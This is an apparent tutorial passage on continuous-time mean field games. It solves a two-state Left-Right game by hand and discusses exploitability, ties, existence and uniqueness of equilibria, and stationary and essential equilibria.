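Going right is the best response to a crowd that stays, but not to a crowd that goes right. If everyone goes right, the left side has the higher reward after 0.91 units of time, and agents who look ahead should go left even sooner. When we solve backward against this new mean field, being on the left is worth about 2 more than being on the right at time 0, and nearly 5 more halfway through the game. The best response is now to go left the whole time. It earns −5.2, while going right earns −47.2, so the exploitability of going right is 42.0.

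In an ordinary decision problem, a lone decision maker eliminates its shortfall by replacing bad actions with maximising ones. In the game, the whole population makes this replacement, which moves the mean field and so changes Q. Here the exploitability rose from 3.6 to 42.0.

The formula also gives a test for equilibrium. Nothing under the integral is negative, so the exploitability is zero exactly when π uses only actions that maximise Q_t(x, u) in every occupied state at almost every time. This is therefore the condition for π to be an equilibrium. "Almost every time" means that any exceptions have total length zero, as when an agent chooses badly at a single instant. Cecchin and Fischer derive the condition for a single optimal agent, who must use maximising actions at almost every moment along its path.

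If agents in occupied states never lose more than δ per unit of time, the exploitability is at most δT. For example, with δ = 0.01 in the Left-Right game, no agent could gain more than 0.5 on average by deviating.

### When two actions are equally good

If two actions tie for the maximum of Q, an agent facing a given crowd can take either or randomise between them. In the frozen example the only tie is at time T, when the choice no longer matters. A tie that lasts for some time is more troublesome in equilibrium, because the way agents break it affects the mean field, which determines whether the tie persists.

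Neumann analyses ties between actions for a constant crowd, with discounted rewards and no final time. Policies in this setting are constant in time, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation becomes βV(x) = max_u Q(x, u), where β is the discount rate. In the Left-Right game, let m be the constant fraction of the crowd on the left. The reward per unit of time is then 3m − 1 higher on the right than on the left, and the advantage of being on the right is D = (3m − 1)/(β + 0.2). The best policy is to go right if m is above 1/3 and left if m is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, all policies are equally good.

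This is an instance of Neumann's result that every such game has a tie for some crowd unless it is trivial. The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many deterministic policies, since each picks one action for each state. Each policy's reward depends continuously on the population distribution, so the set of distributions at which the policy is optimal is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Together these sets cover all distributions. The space of distributions is connected, so we cannot divide it into two or more separate closed pieces. If different policies are optimal for different crowds, at least two of the sets must therefore overlap, and wherever they do, two actions are optimal in the same state. In the Left-Right game, the sets for going left and going right are the intervals from 0 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to 1, which share the point 1/3.

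Lowering the reward on the left by another 2 would make the game trivial, because the reward on the right would then be at least 1 higher at every m.

The argument carries over to a finite horizon if we fix a time and a state. The action values depend continuously on the whole path of the crowd, and we can change any path gradually into any other. So if different paths make different actions optimal at that time and state, then for some path in between, two actions tie for optimal.

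Neumann also shows that when several deterministic policies tie for optimal, a constant policy is optimal exactly when it is a weighted average of them. The set of these averages is called their convex hull. The proof replaces continuous time with a clock that rings at random with rate λ, the highest rate at which an agent can leave any state. At each ring, the agent moves from x to another state x' with probability Λ(x, x', u, μ)/λ, and otherwise stays at x. The discount factor between rings is λ/(β + λ), which is 2/3 in the Left-Right game if β = 0.1.

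In the resulting discrete-time problem, the value of a policy solves an equation that is linear in its action probabilities. If V solves this equation for several optimal deterministic policies, it also solves it for every average of them, so the averages are optimal too. A policy that gives some probability to an action with a lower Q in some state has a lower value in that state. We therefore need to check only the deterministic policies, and the botnet game, with four states and two actions, has 16 of them.

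Doncel and colleagues point out that the set of best responses may not be convex. This does not contradict Neumann, because Doncel and colleagues use a weaker definition of optimality, which allows a best response to prescribe any action in states the agent never reaches. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and does equally well by staying there or by moving to state 2, provided that it acts well in state 2. One best response is to stay in state 1, with a bad action planned for state 2. Another is to move to state 2 and act well there. Averaging the two moves the agent to state 2 and has it take the bad action there part of the time, so the average is not a best response. Neumann requires policies to be optimal from every starting state, which rules out planning a bad action for state 2.

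When several actions are tied for best, an equilibrium may require agents to randomise. *Continuous-time mean field games* notes that the usual approach, which picks one maximising action in advance and then solves for the mean field, can miss such equilibria.

### How a convex cost removes the ties

With the freely chosen rates of Gomes and colleagues, ties do not arise. The agent's problem in state x is to choose rates a(x') that maximise

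Σ_x' a(x') [V_t(x') − V_t(x)] − c(x, μ_t, a).

Gomes and colleagues assume that the cost c is uniformly convex in a, meaning that for some fixed γ > 0 it lies above each of its tangents by at least γ times the squared distance from the point of contact. There is then exactly one best choice of rates, and it is Lipschitz in the differences in V. If these differences change by d, the best rates change by at most d/γ. The best rates are also Lipschitz in the population distribution, with a constant that depends on how strongly the distribution affects the marginal cost of jumping.

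We can put this cost structure into the frozen example. Let an agent on the left choose any rate a ≥ 0 at the cost a²/2 used earlier. The best rate is then D_t, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives dD_t/dt = D_t²/2 − 0.2. The solution is

D_t = 0.632 tanh(0.316(T − t)).

The agent leaves at rate 0.63 when the end is far off. The rate is 0.58 with 5 units of time to go and 0.19 with one unit to go, and it falls smoothly to zero at T. In the original game, the agent instead tries to leave at the full rate of 0.2 until the end.

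Suppose a tiny change in the mean field turns D_t from slightly negative to slightly positive. In the original game, an agent on the left jumps from rate 0 to rate 0.2, while with the quadratic cost its rate rises only just above zero. If the cost is ka²/2, the best rate is D_t/k, so halving k doubles that rate. With rates capped at 0.2 and k close to zero, the response is almost as abrupt as in the original game.

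## A two-state game solved by hand

Neither staying put nor going right is an equilibrium of the Left-Right game. Eich and colleagues published the game's specification and approximated its equilibria numerically, but they give no exact solution. The game is simple enough for us to derive one here.

The game is based on a discrete-time problem in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021). Each agent in a large population chooses once between left and right, and incurs a penalty proportional to the number who choose the same side. If the penalties are equal on the two sides, every agent must choose left with probability one half in equilibrium. No deterministic policy is an equilibrium, because identical agents who do not randomise all choose the same side. In the continuous-time game, agents who try to leave do so at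 different random times, so the population can split without anyone randomising.

### Guessing the path

As before, the reward per unit of time is 3μ_t(L) − 1 higher on the right than on the left. The rewards are equal when μ_t(L) = 1/3, and the game starts with μ_0(L) = 0.4. A reasonable guess is that agents leave the left until the fraction there falls to 1/3, and that it then stays at 1/3 until time 50.

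To test the guess we need D_t = V_t(R) − V_t(L), the advantage of being on the right. Against a crowd frozen at 0.4 it satisfied dD_t/dt = 0.2D_t − 0.2. For any other path of the crowd, we replace the last 0.2 by the current difference in rewards:

dD_t/dt = 1 − 3μ_t(L) + 0.2D_t, with D_50 = 0.

The same equation holds when D_t is negative. Agents on the right then want to leave instead, and they can do so at the same rate of 0.2. The solution is

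D_t = ∫_t^50 e^(−0.2(s−t)) [3μ_s(L) − 1] ds.

So D_t adds up the future differences in reward, with less weight on later ones. If the right remains the better side, the weight e^(−0.2(s−t)) is the probability that an agent who starts trying to leave the left at time t is still on the left at time s.

This formula shows why the crowd cannot stop at some other fraction. Suppose everyone tries to move right until time 0.67, when 35% are on the left, and then stays put. The reward is 0.05 higher on the right from then on, so D_t is close to 0.25 for most of the game, and agents on the left would have done better to keep trying to move right. The exploitability of this policy is 0.78. If everyone stopped when 30% were on the left, the reward would be 0.1 higher on the left, and agents on the right would want to cross back.

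### Leaving the left

While everyone goes right, μ_t(L) = 0.4e^(−0.2t). This reaches 1/3 at

t* = ln(1.2)/0.2 ≈ 0.91.

From t* on, the two sides pay the same, so D_t = 0. Solving backward from t* gives

D_t = 3e^(−0.2t) − 5 + (25/12)e^(0.2t) = (6 − 5e^(0.2t))² / (12e^(0.2t)).

At time 0 this is 1/12, or about 0.083. The square is zero only when e^(0.2t) = 1.2, which is at t*. Before t*, D_t is positive, so leaving the left and staying on the right are both strictly best.

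D_0 was almost 1 against the frozen crowd. It is much smaller here because the difference in rewards starts at 0.2 and disappears within 0.91 units of time. An agent who stayed on the left throughout would collect 0.088 less than one who stayed on the right. If the agent instead keeps trying to leave until t*, the expected shortfall falls to 0.083.

Out of 1,000 agents, about 400 start on the left and try to leave, but only about 67 of them cross before t*. The other 333 can then stop trying, because those who crossed have no further advantage over them.

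The horizon does not affect t* if the game lasts at least 0.91 units of time. In a shorter game, agents would go right until the end.

### Holding the population at one third

After t*, both sides pay −2/3 per unit of time, so V_t(L) = V_t(R) = −(2/3)(50 − t). At t* this is −32.73. An agent who starts on the right also collects −0.58 before t*. The values at time 0 are therefore

V_0(R) = −33 − t*/3 ≈ −33.30 and V_0(L) = V_0(R) − 1/12 ≈ −33.39.

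Weighting these by the initial distribution gives an expected reward of −33.34, compared with −34.0 if everyone stays put from the start and −47.2 if everyone goes right throughout.

We still need a policy that keeps the population at 1/3. With μ_t(L) = 1/3 and μ_t(R) = 2/3, the forward equation becomes

dμ_t(L)/dt = 0.2 [(2/3)π_t(change|R) − (1/3)π_t(change|L)].

The right-hand side is zero exactly when π_t(change|L) = 2π_t(change|R). There are twice as many agents on the right, so each must leave half as often as an agent on the left. Neumann uses the same kind of balance to find stationary equilibria in larger games. If we divide the states into any two groups, the flow from one group to the other must equal the flow back at such an equilibrium.

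"Everyone stays" satisfies the condition, because both probabilities are zero. So does "always change in L, and change half the time in R". Either one completes the candidate equilibrium when combined with going right until t*.

The equilibrium test requires agents to use only actions that maximise Q. The action values are as follows.

| Time | Stay in L | Change in L | Stay in R | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
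| 0 | −0.800 | −0.783 | −0.600 | −0.617 |
| 0.5 | −0.724 | −0.720 | −0.638 | −0.641 |
| After t* | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 |

Before t*, changing is better than staying by 0.2D_t in L and worse by the same amount in R, so going right passes the test. After t*, all actions tie, so any choice passes. The exploitability is therefore zero, and the guess is correct.

In this game, a planner who chose one policy for everybody would produce the same path as the equilibrium. When a fraction m is on the left, the average reward is −2m² − (1 − m)², which is highest at m = 1/3, and no policy can bring the population there sooner. This match depends on the reward in each state being proportional to the fraction of agents there. If the reward on the right were −2/3 however crowded it was, selfish agents would still settle at m = 1/3, but the planner would want only 1/6 of the population on the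 left.

### Why indifference does not settle the policy

After t*, an agent does equally well whatever it does, but only some behaviours of the population as a whole are consistent with equilibrium. In the next table, everyone plays "go right" until t*, and what they do afterwards varies.

| Policy after t* | Fraction on the left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | remains at 1/3 | 0 |
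| Always change in L, half the time in R | remains at 1/3 | 0 |
| Always change on both sides | rises towards 1/2 | 11.0 |
| Go right | falls towards 0 | 42.0 |
| Go left | rises towards 1 | 83.2 |

Against the equilibrium mean field, all five policies yield −33.34 and are best responses. Only the first two satisfy the consistency condition, because they reproduce that mean field when everyone adopts them. When everyone adopts any of the other three, the population moves away from 1/3, the two sides no longer yield the same payoff, and the ties that made the policy optimal disappear.

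*Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game* (2010) treats two-state games in which agents choose their own jump rates, and describes an equilibrium as a fixed point of an operator that takes a policy, computes the mean field it produces and returns a best response. The difficulty in the Left-Right game is that the last step can return infinitely many policies. When we apply the operator to the equilibrium policy, we get the same policy back if we break ties by always staying, but if we break them by always changing, we get the third policy in the table, which is not an equilibrium.

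Something similar happens in games where agents choose when to leave for good. *Optimal stopping in mean field games, an obstacle problem approach* (2017) describes an "indifference region" in which leaving and staying are both optimal. Players there nevertheless leave at a particular rate, which need not be constant.

A policy can also be almost optimal against the equilibrium mean field and still be far from an equilibrium. If a single agent stays put from the start while everyone else follows the equilibrium, it loses only 0.002 in expected reward, because it forgoes a small advantage for less than one unit of time, and only if it starts on the left. But if everyone stays put, the exploitability is 3.6. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) defines an approximate equilibrium as a policy and a mean field such that the policy is within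 ε of optimal against the mean field, and the mean field is exactly the one the policy produces.

### Many policies for one mean field

Many policies hold the population at 1/3. At each time after t*, we can choose any number c_t between 0 and 1/2 and let agents on the right change with probability c_t and agents on the left with probability 2c_t. Before t*, we have no such choice, except at isolated instants. Since crowding lowers rewards in this game, every equilibrium has the same mean field.

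With c_t = 0, nobody moves after t*. With c_t = 1/2, an agent spends on average 5 units of time on each visit to the left and 10 on each visit to the right, and changes sides about 6.5 times before the game ends. About 6.7% of the population crosses in each direction per unit of time, but the fraction on each side is the same as when nobody moves. With finitely many agents, the policies are no longer interchangeable, because a chance departure from 1/3 persists if everyone stays but fades if agents keep moving.

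Cui and Koeppl's game with equal penalties also has infinitely many equilibria, because it includes a final action that affects nobody's reward and that agents can therefore choose arbitrarily. In the Left-Right game, by contrast, the actions after t* move agents between states, and the mean field stays the same only because the two flows cancel.

Neumann points out that the policy may not determine the distribution in a stationary equilibrium either. If everyone in the Left-Right game stays put, any initial distribution remains constant, but staying is optimal only when 1/3 of the players are on the left.

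Small changes to the game can remove most of the family of equilibria. In Neumann's model of customers choosing between two mobile phone providers, trying to switch costs money, and it is never optimal for customers of both providers to try at the same time. If trying to change sides in the Left-Right game lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01 per unit of time, agents leave the left only while D_t is above 0.05. They stop slightly earlier, when about 0.3337 of them are on the left, and staying is strictly best for everyone afterwards.

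Other changes can make randomising necessary. Neumann's customers also face a small risk of switching when they want to stay, for instance because a family member changes the provider. Suppose that agents in the Left-Right game who choose to stay still change sides at rate 0.01, while those who choose to change do so at rate 0.2, as before. To keep 1/3 of the population on the left, agents must leave the left at twice the rate at which they leave the right. A deterministic policy cannot produce this ratio, because its only possible rates are 0.01 and 0.2. If agents on the right always choose to stay, those on the left must leave at rate 0.02, which they achieve by choosing change with probability 5.3%.

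### Starting from other distributions

The same calculation works for any initial distribution. If more than 1/3 of the agents start on the left, agents go right until time 5 ln(3μ_0(L)). With 90% starting on the left, this time is 4.97, and being on the right is initially worth 2.68 more than being on the left. If fewer than 1/3 start on the left, agents go left until time 5 ln(1.5μ_0(R)), which is 2.03 if everyone starts on the right. If the game ends before the share on the left reaches 1/3, agents keep going in the same direction until the end.

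We can combine these solutions into one informed policy. A player goes right when more than 1/3 of the population is on the left, goes left when less than 1/3 is, and stays when the fraction is exactly 1/3. In the infinite population, this policy is a mean field Markov perfect equilibrium in the sense of Höfer and colleagues, and it does not depend on the time remaining.

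## When an equilibrium exists and when there is more than one

We found the equilibrium of the Left-Right game by guessing a path and checking it. If a guess fails in a larger game, the guess may have been bad or the game may have no equilibrium. Doncel and colleagues rule out the second possibility for a wide class of games. They prove that if the rates are Lipschitz in the population distribution and the rewards are continuous in it, there is at least one mean field Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which agents randomise. The cost of jumping need not be convex.

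Doncel and colleagues give a detailed proof for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon and note that it carries over to a finite horizon with no terminal reward. Averboukh's *Control theory approach to continuous-time finite state mean field games* (2021) proves existence with a terminal reward, which may depend on the final population distribution. It also allows rates and rewards to vary with time, but it requires running rewards to be Lipschitz in the distribution, while Doncel and colleagues require only continuity.

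### Why an equilibrium exists

The proof uses a variant of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which concerns maps that assign to each point of a compact convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. If the graph of such a map is closed, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

The Left-Right game with a constant crowd and discounted rewards shows why convexity matters for existence. As we saw, if the fraction m of the crowd on the left is above 1/3, it is best to go right, and the long-run probability that the agent is on the left is 0. If m is below 1/3, it is best to go left, and this probability is 1. At m = 1/3 every policy is optimal, so the probability can take any value from 0 to 1. The graph of the response against m therefore has a vertical piece at 1/3, which crosses the diagonal, where response and crowd agree. If only 0 and 1 were possible at m = 1/3, the graph would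 jump over the diagonal without meeting it.

The theorem can't be applied to policies because the set of best-response policies need not be convex. One best response may assign a bad action to a state that is reached only under another best response. Under the average of the two, a player can reach that state and take the bad action, so the average is not a best response.

Doncel and colleagues avoid this by replacing the policy with flows

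z_t(x, u) = p_t(x) π̂_t(u|x),

the probability that the agent is in state x and takes action u at time t. Against a fixed mean field μ, the agent's problem becomes a linear programme. With the terminal reward included, it is to maximise

∫_0^T Σ_x Σ_u z_t(x, u) r(x, u, μ_t) dt + Σ_x p_T(x) q(x)

subject to z_t(x, u) ≥ 0, Σ_u z_t(x, u) = p_t(x), p_0 = μ_0 and

dp_t(x)/dt = Σ_x' Σ_u z_t(x', u) Λ(x', x, u, μ_t).

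Since μ is fixed, the rewards and rates are known functions of time, and the constraints and total reward are linear in z and p. The average of two optimal solutions satisfies the constraints and gives the same total reward, so it is also optimal. A bad action planned for a state the agent never visits has zero flow, so it does not affect the average. To recover a policy from the average, we divide z_t(x, u) by p_t(x) wherever p_t(x) is positive.

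Cecchin and Fischer prove convexity by considering an agent with two optimal policies that tosses a coin at the start and follows one of them for the whole game. Its distribution over states is the average of the distributions under the two policies. They then replace the coin with a rule that depends only on the time and the current state. The rule chooses each action with the probability that the coin-tossing agent would be using it, given that the agent is in that state at that time. The distribution and the expected reward stay the same.

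We apply the fixed point theorem to paths. For each path μ of the crowd, let Φ(μ) be the set of paths that an agent's distribution can follow under an optimal policy against μ. If μ belongs to Φ(μ), some policy is optimal against μ and produces μ, so that policy is an equilibrium.

The remaining conditions hold for two reasons. First, jump rates are bounded, which limits how steep the paths can be. In the Left-Right game, for example, the fraction on the left changes by at most 0.2 per unit of time. By the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, paths with a common bound on their steepness form a compact set. Second, a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting crowd if agents may randomise. Suppose an agent alternates between stay and change faster and faster. The action at any given instant never settles down, but the agent's path approaches that of someone who chooses each action with probability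 one half. If we allowed only deterministic policies, there might be no policy that produces this limiting path.

Gomes and colleagues can use an ordinary continuous function in their existence proof because, with their convex cost, there is exactly one best response to each crowd. Neither proof shows how to find an equilibrium or how many there are.

Cecchin and Fischer need only continuous rates to show that some policy and mean field together satisfy optimality and consistency. Without the Lipschitz condition on the rates, however, a policy may not determine its mean field. For example, if agents have only one action in the artificial epidemic with infection rate √y, both solutions of the forward equation are equilibrium paths with the same policy.

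### A game with no equilibrium

Continuity of the rewards is harder to drop. Doncel and colleagues give a game with two states and two actions in which everyone starts in state 1. Action a keeps an agent where it is. Action b moves it from state 1 to state 2 at rate 1, and nobody can leave state 2. Action a has reward 0. In either state, action b has reward 1 per unit of time while at most half the population is in state 2, and −1 once more than half is.

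The fraction in state 2 never falls, so the best response is to take b until the fraction passes one half, and a from then on. The actions never tie, so agents have no reason to randomise.

If the fraction of players in state 2 passes one half at some time, everyone stops taking b when exactly half are in state 2. But nobody moves after that, so the fraction never passes one half. If the fraction never passes one half, everyone takes b forever, and the fraction is 1 − e^(−t), which passes one half at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the game has no equilibrium. The argument also works with a finite horizon longer than ln 2.

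Replacing the jump with a steep slope is enough to restore an equilibrium. Suppose the reward for b falls linearly from 1 to −1 as the fraction in state 2 rises from 50% to 51%. Everyone can take b until 50.5% are in state 2, at time 0.70, and then take a. From then on the reward for b is 0, the same as for a, so nobody can gain by deviating.

Continuity is sufficient for an equilibrium to exist, but not necessary. If b gave a reward of 0 when exactly half the agents were in state 2, and the rewards were otherwise unchanged, there would still be a jump, but the share in state 2 could stop at one half in equilibrium. A modeller who uses a bonus that ends at a threshold should therefore decide what the reward is at the threshold itself.

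### When the mean field is unique

The best-known condition for uniqueness comes from Lasry and Lions and is called monotonicity. In the version of Cecchin and Fischer, the transition rates do not depend on the crowd, and the reward splits into two parts,

r(x, u, μ) = r_0(x, u) + r_1(x, μ).

The second part must satisfy

Σ_x [r_1(x, μ) − r_1(x, μ')] [μ(x) − μ'(x)] < 0

for any two different distributions μ and μ'. Roughly, if some agents move, rewards must fall on balance in the states that gain agents relative to the states that lose them. This is true, for example, if r_1 is the gradient of a strictly concave function of μ. If the terminal reward depends on the final distribution, it must satisfy the same inequality with ≤ in place of <.

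The proof is short. Let π and π' be two equilibria with mean fields μ and μ'. Since the rates do not depend on the crowd, an agent who follows π has distribution μ_t whatever the others do. Its reward against a crowd that follows π' is therefore

J(π, π') = A(π) + ∫_0^T Σ_x μ_t(x) r_1(x, μ'_t) dt,

where A(π) collects r_0 and the terminal reward q. Neither equilibrium leaves a gain from switching to the other policy, so

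[J(π, π) − J(π', π)] + [J(π', π') − J(π, π')] ≥ 0.

The terms A(π) and A(π') cancel, which leaves

∫_0^T Σ_x [μ_t(x) − μ'_t(x)] [r_1(x, μ_t) − r_1(x, μ'_t)] dt ≥ 0.

By monotonicity the integrand is negative whenever μ_t and μ'_t differ. Because the paths are continuous, they must be equal at all times.

In the Left-Right game, r_0 is zero and the rates are constant. If the fractions on the left in two distributions differ by d, the sum in the condition is −2d² − d² = −3d², so the game is monotone. Every equilibrium therefore has the mean field we found by hand. The equilibrium policy is not unique, because the actions tie after t*. Cecchin and Fischer prove that the policy is also unique if there is always a single best action.

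The same calculation shows how far an approximate equilibrium can be from the exact one. In the Left-Right game, let π be any policy, and let d_t be the difference at time t between the fraction it puts on the left and the equilibrium fraction. Comparing π with an equilibrium policy as above shows that the exploitability of π is at least 3 ∫_0^50 d_t² dt. A policy with exploitability 0.01 therefore has a root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium path of at most 0.008. Without monotonicity, small exploitability need not imply that a policy is close to an equilibrium path.

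The proof does not cover the epidemic or the botnet, because the rates in those games depend on the crowd. A deviator who keeps the same policy but faces a different crowd has a different distribution over states, so the terms no longer cancel. Such games may still have a unique equilibrium, but this theorem does not prove it. Gomes and colleagues had earlier proved uniqueness for agents who choose their own jump rates, assuming a uniformly convex cost. The argument above does not need that assumption.

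A short horizon can also guarantee uniqueness, because a change in the crowd has little effect on the best response, which in turn has little time to change the crowd. Cecchin and Fischer show that when the horizon is short enough, the map from the crowd's path to a best responder's path brings any two paths closer together, so it has exactly one fixed point.

Their proof needs a uniformly convex cost of jumping, which keeps the best response from changing abruptly, and it can require a very short horizon. If players in the Left-Right game can choose any jump rate a at cost a²/2, and we add the small base rate of jumping that the theorem requires, the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for horizons below about 0.011. With finitely many actions, even a short horizon may not ensure uniqueness, as the next game shows.

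### A game with infinitely many equilibria

Suppose agents prefer the more crowded side, so the reward is μ(L) on the left and μ(R) on the right. Half the agents start on each side, and the rate and horizon are still 0.2 and 50. The sum in the monotonicity condition is now 2d², which has the wrong sign for every pair of distributions.

The advantage of being on the right is

D_t = ∫_t^50 e^(−0.2(s−t)) [1 − 2μ_s(L)] ds.

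If everyone goes left, more than half the agents are on the left at every time after 0, so D_t is negative until the end and going left is optimal. By symmetry, everyone going right is also an equilibrium. Everyone staying is a third, because the reward is then 0.5 on both sides throughout, every action is optimal, and staying keeps half the agents on each side. These three equilibria exist however short the game is, so the short-horizon theorem does not extend to games with finitely many actions.

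In a fourth equilibrium, everyone goes left until some time s and then goes right. Let M = 1 − 0.5e^(−0.2s) be the fraction on the left at time s, and let E = e^(−0.2(50−s)). Integrating over the rest of the game gives

D_s = 5(1 − E)[1 − M(1 + E)].

Agents must be indifferent at the moment they turn, so M(1 + E) = 1, which gives s ≈ 23.3. Before s, the left has the higher reward and D_t is negative. After s, the same formula with the current values of μ_t(L) and the remaining time gives a positive D_t. Agents therefore choose a best action at every moment.

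| Behaviour of the crowd | Fraction on the left at time 50 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes left | 1.000 | 46.3 |
| Everyone goes right | 0.000 | 46.3 |
| Everyone stays | 0.500 | 25.0 |
| Everyone goes left until 23.3, then right | 0.005 | 41.3 |

At time 23.3, 99.5% of the agents are on the left, where the reward is 0.995, and they all start trying to reach the right, where it is 0.005. They leave only because they expect everyone else to leave, since neither the rewards nor the rates change at that moment. The right becomes the better side only at time 26.7, but crossing takes 5 units of time on average, so an agent who waited until then would probably be stuck on the left for a while after the others had gone.

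The same calculation gives an equilibrium for any number of changes of direction. With two changes, the crowd goes left until time 14.5, right until 32.2 and then left again. With ten, the fraction on the left swings between 28% and 72%. Reversing the directions in any of these equilibria gives another one. Because the number of changes is unlimited, the game has infinitely many equilibrium mean fields.

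The starting distribution does not determine which equilibrium occurs either. Even if 90% of the agents start on the left, everyone going right from the beginning is still an equilibrium, with D_0 = 0.5. Predicting what happens requires something beyond the definition of equilibrium, such as a convention or a history of play. Which equilibrium a finite population follows is a separate question.

When there are several equilibria, the value of a position depends on which one is played. In this game, an agent who starts on the left can expect 47.5 if everyone goes left, 45.0 if everyone goes right, 42.6 if the crowd turns once at 23.3 and 25.0 if everyone stays. Averboukh therefore studies the set of all equilibrium values for each starting time and distribution. At the horizon, the values equal the terminal rewards, so we can start from every possible final distribution and run the forward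 equation and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation backward together, with any maximising actions. The combinations of distribution and values this gives at time 0 are exactly those that belong to equilibria.

### Equilibria that do not change over time

A stationary equilibrium consists of a constant policy π and a constant distribution μ. With discounted rewards and no final time, π must be at least as good against μ as any other policy, including policies that vary over time. The distribution must also satisfy the balance equations

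Σ_x' Σ_u μ(x') π(u|x') Λ(x', x, u, μ) = 0 for every state x,

which set the right-hand side of the forward equation to zero. The initial distribution is now part of the solution. We ask whether there is some distribution from which the population would not move, and not what it does from a given start.

Neumann proves that a stationary equilibrium exists under the conditions of Doncel and colleagues, which are Lipschitz rates and continuous rewards. The proof again uses a fixed point among distributions. It maps each distribution μ to the set of distributions that are stationary under some policy optimal against μ, with the rates also evaluated at μ. A distribution belongs to this set if it has flows that balance and use only optimal actions. Both conditions are linear in the flows, so the set is convex.

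To find all the stationary equilibria, Neumann assumes that the chain is irreducible, meaning that under any policy an agent can get from any state to any other, possibly through several jumps. Each deterministic policy then has exactly one balanced distribution for given rates. Neumann shows that the set assigned to μ is the convex hull of the balanced distributions of the deterministic policies that are optimal at μ. We can therefore find the equilibria by working out for which μ each deterministic policy is optimal and what its balanced distribution is there, then looking for every μ that belongs to its own set.

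Neumann applies this to the earlier example of customers of two mobile phone providers. A provider with a fraction m of the customers gives each of them a reward of ln m plus a constant, so the reward rises with the provider's share. Suppose the constants are equal, the discount rate is 0.1, and trying to switch costs 1 per unit of time. Customers who try to switch do so at rate 0.2, and those who want to stay switch anyway at rate 0.01.

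Let m be the fraction of customers with provider 1. If everyone wants to stay, being with provider 2 is worth ln((1 − m)/m)/0.12 more than being with provider 1, where 0.12 is the discount rate plus the two rates of unwanted switching. Trying to switch adds 0.19 to the switching rate and costs 1, so customers of provider 1 want to switch when ln((1 − m)/m) is above 0.12/0.19 = 0.63, which means m is below 0.347. Customers of provider 2 want to switch when m is above 0.653.

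| Fraction m with provider 1 | Optimal behaviour | Balanced fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.347 | Customers of 1 change, those of 2 stay | 0.048 |
| 0.347 | Customers of 1 are indifferent, those of 2 stay | 0.048 to 0.5 |
| Between 0.347 and 0.653 | All stay | 0.5 |
| 0.653 | Customers of 1 stay, those of 2 are indifferent | 0.5 to 0.952 |
| Above 0.653 | Customers of 1 stay, those of 2 change | 0.952 |

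There is an equilibrium wherever m lies in the last column of its own row. This gives five: 0.048, 0.347, 0.5, 0.653 and 0.952. At 0.347, customers of provider 1 must try to change with probability 4.6% to keep the fractions constant. (The logarithm is not continuous at zero, as the existence theorem would require, but every balanced fraction here is at least 0.048, so we could alter the reward near zero without affecting the equilibria.)

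Other parameter values give fewer equilibria. If trying to change costs 5, it is not worthwhile at any balanced distribution, and the even split is the only equilibrium. If it costs 1 but provider 1's constant is higher by 1, there are three equilibria. In one of them, provider 2 still has 95% of the customers, although provider 1 would be better for everyone if the two were the same size.

When rates depend on the crowd, one policy can have several balanced distributions. In Neumann's simplified version of a corruption model, officials are corrupt, honest or reserved, and earn 10, 5 and 0 respectively. Corrupt officials are convicted, and become reserved, at a rate proportional to the fraction of officials who are honest. Honest officials are drawn into corruption at a rate proportional to the fraction who are corrupt. Corrupt and honest officials can also choose to switch between these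 two states. Reserved officials eventually become honest again.

In one example, the conviction rate is 0.6 times the honest fraction, and the rate of being drawn into corruption is 0.3 times the corrupt fraction. Chosen switches and recovery from the reserved state both happen at rate 0.2, and the discount rate is 0.1. Neumann's formulas then imply that an official does better being corrupt when fewer than half the officials are honest, and better being honest when more than half are.

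In one stationary equilibrium everyone is honest, and in another everyone is corrupt, which can last because nobody is left to bring about a conviction. In a third, everyone tries to be corrupt, and the population is 67% corrupt, 11% honest and 22% reserved. In a fourth, agents are indifferent between honesty and corruption, and the population is 20% corrupt, 50% honest and 30% reserved.

Long games can settle near stationary equilibria, which is one reason to study them. Gomes and colleagues prove that, as the horizon grows, the distribution halfway through the game approaches the unique stationary one. They assume that agents choose their own transition rates, that rewards are monotone and the cost is uniformly convex, and that a further condition keeps differences in value between states bounded. Rewards are undiscounted, so at a stationary solution the values of all states change at the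 same constant rate, and only the differences between them stay fixed.

The Left-Right game behaves similarly, since it reaches 1/3 early and can stay there. The game in which agents like company need not behave this way. In its equilibrium with one turn, about 71% of agents are on the left halfway through, however long the game is, although with constant crowds its only equilibria are at 0, 1/2 and 1.

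### Which stationary equilibria survive a small change to the game

Measured rates and rewards are never exact, so an equilibrium that disappears after a tiny change to them is a poor prediction. Neumann (2020), in *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games*, calls a stationary equilibrium essential if every game with nearly the same rates and rewards has a stationary equilibrium close to it in both distribution and policy.

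A small change to a game can remove equilibria, but it cannot create new ones far from the existing ones. If a sequence of games approaches a given game, any limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of that game. So a unique stationary equilibrium is essential, because nearby games have equilibria and these must lie close to it. Neumann also proves that games with only essential equilibria are dense, so an arbitrarily small change can turn any game into one of them.

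In a game with several equilibria, a deterministic equilibrium is essential if its policy is the only optimal one at its balanced distribution and small changes to the rates move that distribution only slightly. The phone customers' equilibria at 0.048, 0.5 and 0.952 meet both conditions.

The test does not cover equilibria in which agents randomise, but we can check the one at 0.347 directly. The net gain from trying to leave provider 1 is positive just below 0.347 and negative just above it. After a small continuous change to the game, the net gain must still be zero somewhere near 0.347, and a slightly different probability of changing restores the balance. The equilibrium at 0.347 is therefore essential, and by symmetry so is the one at 0.653.

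The discounted Left-Right game has no essential stationary equilibria. Many policies keep 1/3 of the agents on the left, but a tiny fee for trying to change rules out all of them except staying. If trying to change instead earns a bonus of 0.001 per unit of time, staying is no longer an equilibrium. All agents on the left then try to change, and agents on the right do so just over half the time.

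The distribution stays close to 1/3 in both cases, so predictions about the distribution are robust here, unlike predictions about behaviour. Games like this are exceptional in Neumann's sense, but modellers can easily write one because it is natural to set a small fee to exactly zero.

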